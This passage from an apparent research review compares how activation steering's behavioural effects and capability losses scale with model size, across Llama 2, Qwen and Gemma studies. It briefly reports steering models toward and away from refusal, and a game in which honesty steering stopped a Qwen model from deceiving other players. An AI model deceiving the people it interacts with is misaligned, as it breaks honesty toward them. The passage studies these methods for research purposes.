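That leaves three usable MMLU results from one family, and they are evidence against the claim. The smallest Qwen lost at most 0.1 points, the 14-billion-parameter model up to 3.2, and the largest about 1.5 in every setting. Because the largest model's loss was about the same whichever vector was used, and whether it was added or subtracted, the loss might come from some other difference between the steered and unsteered runs.

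### Weaker effects in larger models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, measured how model size changes the effect of steering on behaviour. They steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 towards and away from refusal with CAA, adding the vector at every token and trying every layer in turn. The peak effect became smaller as the models grew, and they fitted it with the curve

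peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters, presumably in billions. The curve gives a change in the probability of the refusing answer of about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the drop therefore comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. With three adjustable constants and only three models, the curve could fit almost any set of values that falls and then levels off, so it can't predict the effect in other models.

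Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after the edit. The vector may also have been shorter relative to the residual stream in the larger models, but they did not report this ratio. They ran no capability benchmark, and they leave testing stronger vectors while checking for capability loss to future work.

A larger model that needs a stronger push may lose its advantage. Suppose it loses half as many points as a small model under the same push, but needs k times the push for the same change in behaviour. If losses grow with the square of the push, then

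large model's loss / small model's loss = 0.5 × k²

The two losses are equal at k = 1.4, and at k = 2 the larger model loses twice as much. If losses grow only in proportion to the push, the larger model keeps its advantage until k = 2. Based on the Llama 2 curve, the 13-billion-parameter model would need about 2.3 times the push of the smaller one if the effect on behaviour grows in proportion to the push, which would cancel its advantage in either case. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the benchmark losses for these models at matched effects on behaviour.

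### Why sizes are hard to compare

Raw coefficients are also hard to compare across model sizes. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) lists the strengths used with an earlier method, ODESteer, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: 3 to 4 for Mistral, 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1, 13 to 16 for Qwen2.5 and 20 to 23 for Falcon. If the suitable strength differs about sixfold between models of roughly the same size, using the same coefficient for models with 3 and 32 billion parameters doesn't make the comparison fair.

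Size is also rarely the only difference between the models compared. The Auto Steer study used one model from Llama 3.1 and one from Llama 3.3. Nguyen and colleagues label their 3-billion-parameter Llama as Llama 3, but Meta first released a model of that size with Llama 3.2, so their two Llamas probably differ in training as well as size.

Vector quality can also change with model size, in different ways in different model families. Yu and colleagues checked whether their moral vectors separated moral from neutral posts in the right direction at each layer. The vectors did so at every layer of Qwen2.5 7B, but the direction often reversed at the middle layers of the 14B and 32B versions. In Llama 3.1, the vectors were more stable in the 70B model than in the 8B model.

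A small model with a low unsteered score can also look robust because it has few points to lose. Yang and colleagues suspect this happened with the smaller of their two Gemma 2 models.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In Yu and colleagues' sweep, the base Qwen2.5 7B lost more points than the base Mistral 7B at a strength of −0.4, but it lost 12% of its margin over guessing while Mistral lost 15%. A third measure is the relative increase in mistakes. A 1.5-point loss adds about 9% to the mistakes of a model that scores 82.7%, but about 4% for one that scores 59.6%. A developer who cares about how often a strong model makes mistakes might therefore worry more about a small loss in the larger model.

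### A forecast of a narrowing window

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, predicts that single-vector steering will fail as models become more capable. It argues that weak steering has little effect because the model recovers from it, while strong steering damages the model's abilities. If the range of strengths between the two narrows as models improve, eventually no useful strength will remain.

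The post tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models by steering them towards calling a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the bird. The test measured how often each model gave the wrong answer as the steering strength increased, and the same strengths were also tested on five short Python questions. Larger models were harder to steer, and the largest became incoherent before giving the wrong answer. Two further questions, on geography and planets, showed the same pattern across the three smaller models.

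This test is too small to establish a trend. It has five coding questions, each worth 20 points, so the edge of the useful range is very uncertain. A plain fact may also be unusually hard to override. The author suggests that larger models store facts more redundantly, and expects false facts to be harder to steer towards than other targets. A reader tested a different method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and reported no clear limit, but that method works through the model's weights, so the result is weak evidence about steering vectors.

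The size studies support part of the forecast. The peak effect on refusal shrank with size in Llama 2, and steering at coefficient 1 hardly changed the traits of the largest Qwen. Even when Nguyen and colleagues searched many ways of choosing up to five layers and picked the best after seeing the results, the religion trait in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen rose only from 60.8% to 72.9%. However, they kept the coefficient at 1 throughout, so a larger one might have worked without much damage.

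Some larger models can still be steered usefully. The gentlest honesty method worked on Llama 3.3 70B with an MMLU loss of only about 3 points, and honesty steering stopped the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 from deceiving other players in a game. These studies changed how a model behaved under a malicious prompt or in a game, which may be easier than making it believe something false. They also used methods that adjust the steering for each token, while the forecast is mainly about simpler methods. The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show what will happen in the most capable models of 2026.

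### The closest comparison so far

Yu and colleagues came closest to a fair test of size, because they steered models from the same family at matched relative strengths. When they subtracted the vector at a strength of 0.4, the base Qwen2.5 7B model lost 12% of its margin over guessing, and the base 14B model lost 2%. But they also steered the models at different depths, about 64% of the way through the layers of the 7B model and 52% for the 14B model. The instruction-tuned versions of both models lost nothing.

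Steering models at the same relative strength did not change their behaviour by the same amount. The tuned Qwen models' questionnaire answers moved a quarter to half as much as the base models' answers. But the tuned version's answers moved about 3.5 times as much as the base version's in Llama 3.1 8B, and about 20 times as much in Mistral 7B. Equally strong steering can therefore change two models' behaviour by very different amounts for the same benchmark loss.

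None of these studies compared benchmark losses across several sizes of one model family while matching how much steering changed each model's behaviour. The Qwen2.5 models would suit this test because they come in sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers could choose a trait that the largest model does not already show, steer each model at the same relative depth, and adjust the strength until each model's behaviour changed by the same amount. Running GSM8K as well as MMLU, with every generated token steered, would show whether losses are as small on long answers as on single-letter ones.
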